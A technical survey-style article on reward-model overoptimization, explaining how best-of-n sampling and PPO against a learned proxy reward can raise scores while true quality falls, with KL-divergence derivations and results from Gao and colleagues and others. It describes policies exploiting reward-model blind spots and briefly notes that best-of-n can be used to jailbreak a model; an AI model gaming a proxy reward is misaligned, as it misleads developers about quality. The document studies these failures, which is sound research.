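# How true quality falls when a proxy reward is optimized by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning

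## Optimizing a language model against an imperfect reward

Reward-model overoptimization is the loss of real quality that occurs when developers optimize a language model too strongly for an imperfect score of its quality. The score usually comes from a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict human judgments. Developers can have the language model write several answers and keep the one that scores highest (best-of-n sampling), or they can train it to write answers that score higher (reinforcement learning). With both methods, quality rises at first but can later fall while the score keeps rising. The two declines may not be the same phenomenon, although they look alike.

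Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response. Researchers call this distribution a *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. The *base policy*, or reference policy, is the distribution before any optimization against the reward. It is usually a model that developers have already fine-tuned on examples written by people.

### A score learned from comparisons

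Nobody can write down a formula for a good summary, but most people can pick the better of two. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) built a reward model from such judgments. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) scaled the method up on Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Their labelers read a post and two summaries and chose the better summary. The researchers then gave a language model a new output layer that produces a single number, and trained the model so that this number predicted the labelers' choices.

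The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A response that scores one point higher has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores three points higher has about a 95% chance. Training adjusts the network to maximize the probability of the choices the labelers made.

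The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score leaves the fit equally good. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the zero point (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*), and researchers choose one by convention. Stiennon and colleagues set the average score of the human-written summaries to 0, while other groups set the base policy's average to 0, so a reward of 2.0 cannot be interpreted without knowing which convention was used.

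Such a reward model judges ordinary text quite well. When Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in a summary, their larger reward model (6.7 billion parameters) scored the correct version higher about 97% of the time. But it had blind spots: when people improved a summary by shortening it, the model preferred the improved version less than two thirds of the time, compared with about 76% for human judges. A smaller model (1.3 billion parameters) scored a summary higher about two thirds of the time when "What should I do?" was added to the end, even though nobody on the forum was asking for advice. The larger model mostly avoided this mistake, but it ranked a post's title written twice above the plain title about 40% of the time, more often than the smaller model did.

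Errors like these matter little as long as the reward model scores ordinary summaries, which seldom repeat their titles. But optimization searches for high scores, so it will also find summaries that score well because of these errors.

The learned score is therefore a *proxy reward*. The *gold reward* is whatever measure an experiment treats as true quality, which in the early work meant the verdicts of human labelers. Human verdicts are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used one large reward model in place of the humans and trained smaller proxies on its labels. Neither kind of gold reward measures true quality perfectly. Labelers in the 2019 project often gave high ratings to text that the researchers thought mediocre. The team on a later human-labeling project worked hard to bring the two groups into agreement, and reported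 that labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other.

### Two ways to use the score

In *best-of-n* sampling, the simple method, the base policy writes $n$ independent responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The weights don't change, so every response still comes from the base policy, but each answer takes $n$ times as much computation. Only the ranking of the responses matters, so changing the reward scale has no effect if the order stays the same.

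The other way is reinforcement learning, which changes the policy itself. The usual algorithm in this literature is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method, meaning that it adjusts the network's weights directly in the direction that raises expected reward. In outline it runs as a loop:

1. The current policy writes a batch of responses, and the reward model scores each one as a whole.
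2. A separate value network estimates what score the policy could have expected.
3. The algorithm raises the probability of the tokens (word fragments) that led to better scores than expected, and lowers the probability of those that led to worse ones.
4. It limits how far the new policy's probabilities can profitably move from the previous policy's in a single update, by clipping their ratio.
5. The loop starts again, with the *updated* policy writing the next batch.

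Best-of-n always samples from the base policy, however large $n$ is, whereas PPO samples from a policy that its earlier updates have already changed. Small shifts therefore compound, and after many rounds the model can write text that the base policy would practically never have produced. PPO does its extra computation during training, so the finished model needs to write only one answer per prompt.

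### Measuring the distance from the base policy

To compare runs, researchers need a number for how far optimization has moved a policy. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of the optimized policy $\pi$ from the base policy $\pi_0$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}.$$

The KL divergence of the optimized policy from the initial policy is the average logarithm of the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one, weighted by the new probabilities. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. For a set of prompts, the divergence is averaged over the prompts.

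Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C. The base policy gives A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. After some optimization, the policy gives C half the time and A and B a quarter each.

| Answer | Base policy | Optimized policy | Log-ratio | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.693 | −0.173 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.50 | +0.693 | +0.347 |

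The contributions add up to 0.173 nats. If optimization continues until the policy always gives C, only C's term is nonzero and the divergence is $\log(1/0.25) = 1.386$ nats. The divergence would be half as large if the policy always gave A instead, which the base policy already favored.

An OpenAI post on the mathematics of Goodhart's law gives a general version of that last case. If a policy draws from the base policy until a response falls in some chosen set, then returns that response, its KL divergence from the base policy is minus the logarithm of the set's probability under the base policy. A divergence of ten nats, for example, corresponds to answering only from a set that the base policy hits about once in 22,000 tries.

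Swapping the two policies changes the KL divergence, so it is not a distance in the geometric sense. This asymmetry is useful here. The divergence stays finite when the optimized policy drops most of what the base policy would say, as in the all-C example, but it is infinite if the optimized policy puts any weight on a response that the base policy gives probability zero.

The divergence from the base policy is a useful measure partly because it is easy to compute. A language model supplies the probability of each token it writes, so anyone with both models can estimate the divergence by sampling responses and adding up log-ratios token by token. For best-of-n, a short formula gives the value from $n$ alone. The more important reason is that the reward model learned from comparisons between texts written by the base policy or closely related models. The farther a policy moves from the base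 policy, the less informative those comparisons are about the text it produces.

That same worry leads developers to put the divergence into the training objective. Stiennon and colleagues gave each response the reward

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)},$$

whose average over the policy's responses is the expected proxy reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence. Training on it is *KL-regularized* reinforcement learning. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy near home and a small one lets it roam. The authors wanted two things from the penalty: to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and to stop it from producing outputs too unlike those the reward model had seen.

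KL divergence is still an imprecise measure of how hard a policy has been optimized. As Gao and colleagues note, changes to a policy that are unrelated to the reward add to the divergence without moving either proxy or gold reward. A small, well-aimed change can move the rewards while adding little to the divergence. Two policies at the same KL may therefore have been optimized to different degrees.

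### Goodhart's law and the first sightings

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975, though Gao and colleagues trace the modern wording to Keith Hoskin in 1996 and some of the underlying ideas to Donald Campbell in 1969. For a reward model, the measure is the proxy reward, which becomes a target when someone uses it to select outputs or train a language model.

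A *Goodhart curve* makes Goodhart's law quantitative by plotting gold reward against how hard the proxy reward has been optimized. The horizontal axis is usually KL divergence from the base policy, but it can also be $n$ or the proxy reward itself. If the proxy were perfect, the curve would only rise. *Overoptimization* is the part of the curve where gold reward falls as proxy reward rises.

Stiennon and colleagues drew one of the first such curves for a language model, using human judges. In their main result, labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the human-written references 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate human summaries. To test how much they could optimize against the reward model before quality fell, they also trained PPO policies with different values of $\beta$ against an earlier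 version of it, and asked labelers to compare samples from each policy with the reference summaries.

Light optimization against the reward model improved the summaries. With more optimization, the labelers' actual preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions, and eventually the two became *anti-correlated*. The reward model's score was then worse than uninformative, because higher-scoring summaries tended to be worse.

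OpenAI's account of its work, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, prints three summaries of a post by a 28-year-old who wonders if he is too old to start gymnastics. Two are sensible. The third, evidently from an overoptimized policy, opens "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" and gets worse from there, though it still roughly conveys the gist of the post. The account also reports that the best samples had a predicted reward at roughly the 99th percentile of the human-written summaries. This suggests that the reward model stopped being useful at about the point where human examples ran out, but it is a single observation on a single reward model.

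An appendix to the 2020 paper also gives an early comparison of the two methods. At the same average proxy reward, labelers judged best-of-n and PPO summaries to be of similar quality, but the PPO policy was farther from the base policy in KL divergence. The paper does not report the data behind this comparison, so the result is weak evidence, but later and more careful measurements raised the same puzzle.

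A year later, the two methods also differed in answer quality. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web through a text-only browser. They first trained the model to imitate human demonstrators, then optimized it against a reward model by best-of-n sampling and, separately, by reinforcement learning with PPO. Labelers preferred the best-of-64 answers to those of the imitation-only model 68% of the time, but preferred the PPO-trained model's answers to the same baseline only 58% of the time. Combining the two methods improved little on best-of-64 alone.

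Best-of-64's better result does not by itself show that the two methods respond differently to imperfect rewards in general, because other differences could explain it. Best-of-64 makes 64 attempts at every question where the trained model makes one, and each attempt visits its own web pages, so the reward model selects from 64 separate pieces of research. Nakano and colleagues suggest this explanation and add that reinforcement learning needs careful tuning. They also note that most of the reward model's training comparisons came from imitation and best-of-n policies, which may have made the reward model harder for best-of-n to exploit than for PPO.

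The difference in KL distance is harder to explain away, because the PPO model moved nearly four times as far for the smaller gain. The team stopped the largest PPO run at about 12 nats, after comparing a couple of KL budgets using human judges, whereas best-of-64 moves a policy only about 3.2 nats by the formula above. A second reward model, trained on separate data as a check, predicted human preferences well for best-of-n up to 64, but the team did not find it a good predictor for policies trained with reinforcement learning.

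By the end of 2021, one project had found that human-judged quality fell under PPO, and another had found that best-of-n beat reinforcement learning, for reasons nobody had separated. The controlled curves of 2022 made it possible to compare how true quality rises and falls under the two methods. A more basic question is whether best-of-n and KL-regularized reinforcement learning aim at the same distribution of answers or only share a starting point. Neither of the earlier projects explained why true quality falls instead of leveling off, as it would if the proxy had simply run out of information.

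## How far best-of-n moves the output distribution

The KL divergence of 3.2 nats for WebGPT's best-of-64 policy comes from the formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$, where $n$ is the number of responses drawn. The formula depends only on $n$ because best-of-n uses only the ranking of the responses.

### From ranks to nats

The *proxy quantile* $u$ of a response is the share of the base policy's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. Suppose for now that the base policy has so many possible responses that each has negligible probability, and that no two get the same score. The quantile of a single draw is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 because, by definition, a tenth of draws land in the top tenth, and likewise for any other fraction.

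Best-of-n returns the draw with the highest reward quantile. That quantile is below $t$ only if all $n$ draws are below $t$, which happens with probability $t^n$, so its density at $u$ is $n u^{n-1}$. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) gives a simple example in which the base policy draws a number uniformly between 0 and 1 and the reward increases with the number. The best-of-n policy then draws $y$ with density $n y^{n-1}$.

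A single draw has density 1 at every quantile, so the winner's density is also the factor by which best-of-n changes a response's probability:

$$\frac{\pi_n(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} = n\,u^{\,n-1}.$$

With $n = 64$, a response at the very top of the proxy reward ranking becomes 64 times as likely, and a response at the median is almost never selected. Best-of-64 makes responses above a quantile of about 0.936 (the top 6.4%) more likely and all the others less likely.

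The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winner's own distribution:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_n\,\|\,\pi_0) = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The last step uses the average of $\log u$ for the winner. For a single draw, $-\log u$ follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. The winner has the smallest $-\log u$ of the $n$ draws, and the smallest of $n$ such variables has mean $1/n$, so the average of $\log u$ for the winner is $-1/n$.

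| $n$ | $\log n$ | KL divergence (nats) | Median quantile of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.193 | 0.707 |
| 4 | 1.386 | 0.636 | 0.841 |
| 16 | 2.773 | 1.835 | 0.958 |
| 64 | 4.159 | 3.175 | 0.989 |
| 1,000 | 6.908 | 5.909 | 0.9993 |
| 60,000 | 11.002 | 10.002 | 0.99999 |

OpenAI's post on Goodhart's law introduces the formula by first roughly approximating best-of-n as sampling from the top $1/n$ of the distribution, which would give a KL divergence of $\log n$ nats. For large $n$, the exact value is about one nat lower because the selected sample falls outside the top $1/n$ about 37% of the time.

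Each further nat of distance multiplies the number of draws needed by about 2.7, and ten nats takes roughly 60,000 draws per prompt. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning typically reached about ten nats in settings such as summarization before true quality began to fall. The smallest step available with best-of-n is best-of-2, and even that can be too large. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, forecast how human ratings respond to gentle optimization, and they check their forecasts only up to 0.10 nats, about half the distance of best-of-2. To get smaller steps, they return a best-of-n answer some of the time and an ordinary answer otherwise.

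The derivation does not depend on the quality of the reward model. A scorer that assigned every possible response a fixed random number would move the policy exactly as many nats as a perfect judge. The divergence measures how strongly best-of-n selects, and only the gold reward measures whether that selection improved the responses.

### When answers repeat

Language models produce discrete text, and for some prompts they give the same answer most of the time. A duplicate answer doesn't give best-of-n another option to choose from. Most early work, including the summarization project and the 2022 scaling-law paper, treated the formula as exact, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proved that it is only an upper bound.

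They begin with the exact probability that best-of-n returns a given response. Let $F(y)$ be the share of base-policy draws that score no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the share that score strictly lower. The winner is $y$ when all $n$ draws score no higher than $y$ and at least one of them is $y$ itself. If all responses have distinct scores, that gives

$$\pi_n(y\mid x) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n.$$

The three-answer policy from the introduction gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. If the reward model ranks C above B and B above A, best-of-2 returns A with probability $0.5^2 = 0.25$, B with probability $0.75^2 - 0.5^2 = 0.3125$, and C with the remaining 0.4375. The divergence is 0.141 nats, while the formula gives 0.193.

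The error can become much larger. Beirami and colleagues take a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Best-of-n returns the worse output only if all $n$ draws produce it, which has probability $2^{-n}$. The exact divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_n\,\|\,\pi_0) = \log 2 - h(2^{-n}),$$

where $h(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$ is the binary entropy. Entropy is never negative, so the divergence cannot exceed $\log 2$, or 0.693 nats, however many samples anyone draws. Once the policy always gives the better output, it has nowhere further to go. At $n = 1{,}000$ the formula still gives 5.9 nats.

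The proof shows why the formula can overestimate the divergence but never underestimate it. It arranges the responses along the interval from 0 to 1 in order of score, giving each a segment as long as its base probability. The continuous calculation tracks where the winning quantile falls within a segment, which is more likely to be near the right end than the left. But every point in a segment stands for the same text, so ignoring these positions removes part of the difference between the two distributions and leaves the true divergence.

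How much disappears depends on how often the base policy repeats itself. Beirami and colleagues show that the gap is at most $2n(n-1)$ times the probability that two independent draws coincide. If no output has probability above $\delta$, then

$$0 \;\le\; \log n - \frac{n-1}{n} - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_n\,\|\,\pi_0) \;\le\; 2n(n-1)\,\delta.$$

Since $n$ draws contain $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, the bound is four times the expected number of identical pairs, so counting duplicates in the samples is enough to check the formula. If batches of 64 contain on average one identical pair per thousand prompts, the formula is off by at most about 0.004 nats.

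For long answers the gap is negligible. A hundred-token response whose tokens have a typical probability of one half has probability $2^{-100}$, around $10^{-30}$, and if every response is that improbable, the formula is accurate even at 60,000 draws. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) rely on this reasoning in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*. They state the formula as an equality for continuous rewards and argue in a footnote that real language models come very close to satisfying it.

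The formula can be too high for short factual answers. Beirami and colleagues ran four prompts, including "What is the capital of France?" and a request for three tips on staying healthy, through Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google. On the two prompts whose answers varied least, the formula was already well above a tighter upper bound at about 20 draws. They call the prompts cherry-picked, and their reward was the response's own log-likelihood under the base model, which favors responses the model tends to repeat. A second run that rewarded short answers instead showed similar trends. These runs show that the error can appear at ordinary values of $n$, but not how common it is across real prompts.

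The gap between the formula and the true divergence grows without limit as $n$ increases. The true divergence levels off at $\log(1/\varepsilon_\infty)$, where $\varepsilon_\infty$ is the base probability of the highest-scoring response, while the formula keeps growing with $\log n$. When the base distribution is uniform over 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 outputs, the true divergence levels off once $n$ is roughly the number of outputs.

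When the best answer is very rare, the divergence rises in steps instead. In one of the constructed examples, four outputs share nearly all the probability and a fifth, the best of all, has probability 0.0001. With 100 draws, best-of-n mostly returns the best of the four common outputs, and the divergence is about 1.4 nats, while the formula gives 3.6. The divergence then barely changes until $n$ approaches 10,000 and the rare output starts to appear, when it begins rising toward $\log 10{,}000$, or 9.2 nats.

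Coarse scores have a similar effect even when every response is different. Choi and colleagues show that when different responses can share a score and ties for the top score are broken at random, the best-of-n policy converges, as $n$ grows, to the base policy restricted to the top-scoring responses. If a judge scores in whole numbers and gives full marks to a fifth of the base policy's answers, the KL divergence from the base policy can never exceed $\log 5$, or about 1.6 nats.

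### Estimating the divergence from the winner

Computing the exact divergence takes the score of every possible response, which nobody has. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that needs only the base policy's probability $\varepsilon$ for the response that best-of-n returned:

$$d_n(\varepsilon) = (1-\varepsilon)^n\Big(\log n + (n-1)\log(1-\varepsilon) - \tfrac{n-1}{n}\Big) + \big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\big)\log\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varepsilon}.$$

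In practice, one runs best-of-n on a prompt, computes $\varepsilon$ from the winner's token log-probabilities under the base policy, and averages $d_n(\varepsilon)$ over many runs. The expression assumes the winner is the best possible response. Its second term is the contribution of that response, and its first term treats all lower-ranked responses as a continuum. When $n\varepsilon$ is tiny, the estimate reduces to the familiar $\log n - (n-1)/n$. When $n\varepsilon$ is large, it approaches $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, the KL divergence from the base policy of a policy that always gives that response.

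In the two-outcome example $\varepsilon$ is always one half, so the estimate does not vary from run to run:

| $n$ | Formula | Estimator | Exact divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.179 | 0.131 |
| 4 | 0.636 | 0.499 | 0.459 |
| 16 | 1.835 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 64 | 3.175 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The estimator never exceeds the formula. With the true $\varepsilon_\infty$ in place of the winner's probability, the expression is a proven upper bound on the divergence. The average of the computable version is only conjectured to be an upper bound, though the conjecture held in tens of thousands of randomly generated numerical cases. The estimate is less reliable when the best answer is rare, because it then jumps depending on whether that answer appeared among the $n$ draws.

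### Beyond finite lists of answers

The proof by Beirami and colleagues sorts the possible responses by score, and it assumes that there are finitely many and that no two have the same score. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proves the same bound without either assumption by constructing the responses from random noise.

1. Draw $n$ independent exponential variables and note the largest. The KL divergence between the distribution of that maximum and the distribution of a single variable is exactly $\log n - (n-1)/n$.
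2. Turn each variable into a reward with a nondecreasing function, chosen so that a single variable yields the base policy's distribution of rewards. Because the function preserves order, the largest variable becomes the reward of the best-of-n winner.
3. Turn each reward into a response by drawing at random from the base policy's responses with that reward. If the system breaks ties at random, the same rule serves both policies.

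The proof finishes with the *data-processing inequality*, a standard theorem of information theory: passing two distributions through the same procedure, even a random one, can never make them easier to tell apart. Steps 2 and 3 apply one procedure to two distributions that start $\log n - (n-1)/n$ apart, so the resulting policies are at most that far apart. Equality holds when no step loses information, for example when the outputs form a continuum, each output has a distinct reward, and the reward distribution has no jumps or gaps. The argument doesn't depend on the outputs being text, so the bound also covers image generators whose outputs form a continuum.

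The data-processing inequality also holds for many other measures of difference, and Mroueh obtains a bound for each by computing it on the exponential variables:

| Measure | Bound for best-of-n | At $n = 64$ |
|---|---|---|
| KL of best-of-n from the base policy | $\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$ | 3.17 |
| KL of the base policy from best-of-n | $n - 1 - \log n$ | 58.8 |
| Chi-squared divergence | $\frac{(n-1)^2}{2n-1}$ | 31.3 |
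| Total variation | $n^{-1/(n-1)} - n^{-n/(n-1)}$ | 0.92 |

The first two rows compare the same two policies, but their values differ by a factor of more than 18. The reverse KL is much larger because best-of-64 almost never gives answers from the lower half of the base policy's range, and those answers add heavily to the KL in that direction.

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to the same set of outputs. For best-of-64, that set is the top 6.4% of base-policy outputs, which best-of-64 hits 98.5% of the time. Choi and colleagues use the chi-squared divergence to show how well a researcher can imitate best-of-n by reweighting a pool of scored base-policy outputs instead of drawing new ones. The heavy weights on the top few outputs reduce the pool's effective size to a fraction $(2n-1)/n^2$ of its actual size. A pool of 1,000 outputs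 therefore has an effective size of about 234 when imitating best-of-8 and only 31 when imitating best-of-64.

### How often the winner wins

Another common measure of optimization is the win rate, the probability that the optimized policy's output beats a fresh one from the base policy. For best-of-n, with the proxy reward as judge, a counting argument is enough. Draw $n+1$ responses from the base policy, set one aside as the opponent, and let best-of-n choose from the rest. Each of the $n+1$ is equally likely to be the best of them all, so the opponent wins one time in $n+1$ and best-of-n wins with probability

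$$\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

The win rate of $n/(n+1)$ is 67% for best-of-2, 80% for best-of-4 and 98.5% for best-of-64. Gui and colleagues find that this is close to the highest win rate any policy with the same KL divergence could reach. When ties count as half a win, Beirami and colleagues prove that $n/(n+1)$ is an upper bound. The actual win rate is lower by at most $(n-1)\delta/2$, and as $n$ grows the gap approaches half the probability of the best response. In the two-outcome example the win rate levels off at 75%, because half of the responses it is compared against are also the better output and tie.

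Repeated outputs affect the win-rate bound less than the KL formula, because the bound's error grows in proportion to $n$ rather than $n^2$. With $n = 64$ and no output more probable than one in 10,000, the KL formula is guaranteed to be within 0.8 nats of the true KL divergence, and the win rate is within 0.3 percentage points of its bound.

These win rates are all computed from the reward model's scores, so they are guaranteed in advance and don't measure quality. WebGPT's best-of-64 answers should score higher on the reward model than the imitation-only model's answers about 98% of the time, as long as answers seldom repeat, but human labelers preferred them 68% of the time.

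### A cap on every set of outputs

The density $n u^{n-1}$ is at most $n$, so best-of-n cannot make any response more than $n$ times as likely as it was under the base policy. The same bound can be derived without quantiles. Suppose a set of outputs, such as all answers with an invented citation, has probability $p$ under the base policy. Best-of-n can return a member of the set only if at least one of its $n$ draws is a member, which has probability $1-(1-p)^n \le np$.

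The argument doesn't depend on the reward, so the cap holds even with ties, repeated answers or a reward model that strongly favors invented citations. It also applies to any other rule that returns one of the $n$ draws. *ExpBoN* (2026) studies a rule that adds random noise to the scaled scores before picking the winner, and proves that the factor is again at most $n$ and the KL divergence at most $\log n$. The noise also keeps each response's probability from falling below a floor set by the size of the noise and the range of the rewards, whereas plain best-of-n has no such floor.

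A limit on KL divergence alone gives no comparable protection. Suppose the base policy produces some disastrous answer once in a million tries. Best-of-64 returns it at most 64 times in a million. Another policy with the same KL divergence, 3.17 nats, can give that answer about 27% of the time, more than 4,000 times as often as best-of-64, if it otherwise behaves like the base policy. This is possible because KL divergence is an average, so one answer can become far more likely if little else changes. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses this property to show that, when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can score arbitrarily well on the proxy under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the base model.

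The idea of limiting optimization by tying it to a base distribution predates these language models. *New paper* (2015), a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented Jessica Taylor's work on *quantilizers*, a proposed alternative to agents that maximize a utility function. Such a function might omit things its designers care about. For example, an agent told to make money on the stock market might cause a crash. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of a base distribution, so it multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most $1/q$. Best-of-n gives a similar guarantee, but with a gradual cutoff instead of a sharp one.

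How much protection the cap gives depends on $n$ and on the base policy. With 60,000 draws, an answer that the base policy gives one time in a million can be returned nearly 6% of the time. Beirami and colleagues point out that an attacker who chooses the reward can effectively jailbreak a model with best-of-n, that is, get forbidden output from it. Someone who can draw 10,000 responses and keep the worst has about a 63% chance of finding a lapse that occurs once in 10,000 responses.

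The cap also depends on selecting among complete responses. In *blockwise* best-of-n, the model writes $n$ candidate continuations of a fixed length, keeps the best, and continues from there. Each block can multiply probabilities by $n$, and these factors compound across blocks. Beirami and colleagues show that the divergence is at most the expected number of blocks times the value given by the usual formula. Best-of-4 over eight blocks may therefore move the distribution up to 5.1 nats and make some outputs up to 65,536 times as likely. Plain best-of-n needs about 440 full responses to move 5.1 nats. The blockwise method requires a reward model that can score unfinished text.

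### Best-of-n points on published plots

Researchers who plot reward against KL divergence usually calculate the best-of-n coordinate from the formula. When answers repeat, the true divergence is smaller than the formula gives, so the points are too far to the right. Beirami and colleagues call the published curves conservative because the policy reached its proxy reward or win rate with less divergence than the plot shows. The error is too small to see for varied, paragraph-length answers. It becomes visible when answers are short, or when the base policy is sampled with so little randomness that it keeps producing the same text.

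The error grows with $n$, so it changes the shape of a curve as well as its position. The two-outcome policy stops moving at 0.69 nats, and its later points should all overlap there. Plotted with the formula, they instead spread from about 2 to 10 nats at a steady 75% win rate, and the policy appears able to withstand any amount of optimization. A flat stretch at large $n$ can thus mean that the base policy has run out of new answers, which a count of duplicates would reveal.

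This error does not affect trained policies, because researchers estimate their divergence directly from log-probabilities. Correcting a plot therefore moves only the best-of-n curve, and always to the left. Best-of-n then looks more efficient than in the published plot while gold reward is rising, but less efficient if gold reward later falls, because the decline begins after fewer nats.

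## The measured curves for best-of-n and for reinforcement learning

In 2022, Gao and colleagues used a reward model in place of human judges, which let them measure enough points on each Goodhart curve to fit a formula to it. They worked with GPT-3-era models, and later work still starts from their formulas.

### A reward model in place of the labelers

The experiments use the setting of InstructGPT, the instruction-following version of GPT-3 that OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The policy gets one prompt, writes one response and receives one score. Most InstructGPT prompts came from users of OpenAI's API, and nearly half asked for a piece of writing, such as a short story.

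The gold reward is InstructGPT's reward model, which has 6 billion parameters and was trained on labelers' rankings of four to nine responses per prompt. It is a fair substitute for a labeler, but no better than one. The InstructGPT team trained similar reward models on some labelers and tested them on others, and the models predicted 69.6% of the new labelers' choices. The labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

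From there the experiment runs as follows:

1. The base policy is a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters (6 billion in one comparison), fine-tuned on human demonstrations.
2. The policy writes pairs of responses to the same prompt. The gold model scores both, and the higher-scoring one counts as preferred. The team made 100,000 of these synthetic comparisons and held back a tenth for testing.
3. Proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters train on the other 90,000.
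4. Best-of-n and PPO each optimize against a proxy, and the gold model scores what comes out.

The labels contain no noise, since the response with the higher gold score always wins, so a proxy's errors come only from its size, data and training. The team also tried drawing the labels at random according to the gold scores, and got noisier results. They trained two proxies smaller than 3 million parameters as well, but left them out because they did barely better than chance.

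The PPO runs used no KL penalty, except in one set of experiments that tested its effect. There, the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold reward without improving gold reward at a given KL divergence. The other PPO settings were mostly defaults, and Gao and colleagues warn that different settings might give different trends.

After the runs, the team shifted every reward model's scores so that the base policy averaged 0 and rescaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1. A gold reward of 0.5 is therefore half a standard deviation above the base policy's average.

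This design measures only the loss from optimizing a proxy instead of the gold model. The curves don't show any mismatch between the gold model and what people want. In a forum discussion of the paper, its first author, posting as leogao, wrote that this second mismatch plausibly contains most of the difficulty of giving an AI system the right objective. The 2023 conference version by Gao and colleagues adds that the method can only give a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably grows as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. The proxies and the gold model all derive from GPT-3, so they may share faults, which the gold model cannot penalize.

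### One batch of answers for the whole best-of-n curve

Gao and colleagues estimated every point of the best-of-n curve from one batch of answers, using an estimator that Nakano and colleagues had derived for WebGPT. Measuring best-of-1,000 directly would mean drawing 1,000 answers, finding the one with the highest proxy reward and looking up its gold reward. That uses 1,000 answers to get one noisy number, and best-of-500 would need a fresh set.

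Draw $N$ answers to a prompt, where $N$ is at least as large as the largest $n$ of interest. Any $n$ of them make a valid best-of-n trial, so the estimator averages the winner's gold reward over all possible subsets of size $n$. Nobody has to list the subsets. Sort the answers by proxy reward, from worst to best, and call the answer at rank $i$ $y_{(i)}$. It wins a subset exactly when the other $n-1$ members all come from the $i-1$ answers below it, which happens in $\binom{i-1}{n-1}$ of the $\binom{N}{n}$ subsets. The estimate is

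$$\hat R_n = \sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\; r_{\text{gold}}\big(y_{(i)}\big).$$

The proxy reward determines the weights used to average the gold rewards. Each subset gives an unbiased estimate of the best-of-n gold reward, so the average over subsets is also unbiased.

Gao and colleagues print a series of best-of-n winners for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", chosen by a 12-million-parameter proxy. To illustrate the arithmetic, we treat the first four winners as if they were a whole batch ($N = 4$). The last four columns give each answer's weight.

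| Answer, in short | Proxy | Gold | $n=1$ | $n=2$ | $n=3$ | $n=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 | 1/4 | 2/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 | 1/4 | 3/6 | 3/4 | 1 |
| **Estimated gold reward** | | | −0.053 | 0.081 | 0.005 | −0.154 |

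Even this small batch gives a Goodhart curve. Going from one draw to two mostly gets rid of the mussels, and going from two to four replaces the right answer with a wrong one that the proxy scores higher.

At realistic sizes the binomial coefficients are far too large for ordinary computer arithmetic. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025), which uses the same weights to train models on the best of several attempts, cancels the common factors first. In the notation used here, the weight of rank $i$ becomes

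$$\frac{n}{N-n+1}\prod_{j=1}^{n-1}\frac{i-j}{N-j+1},$$

a product of ordinary fractions.

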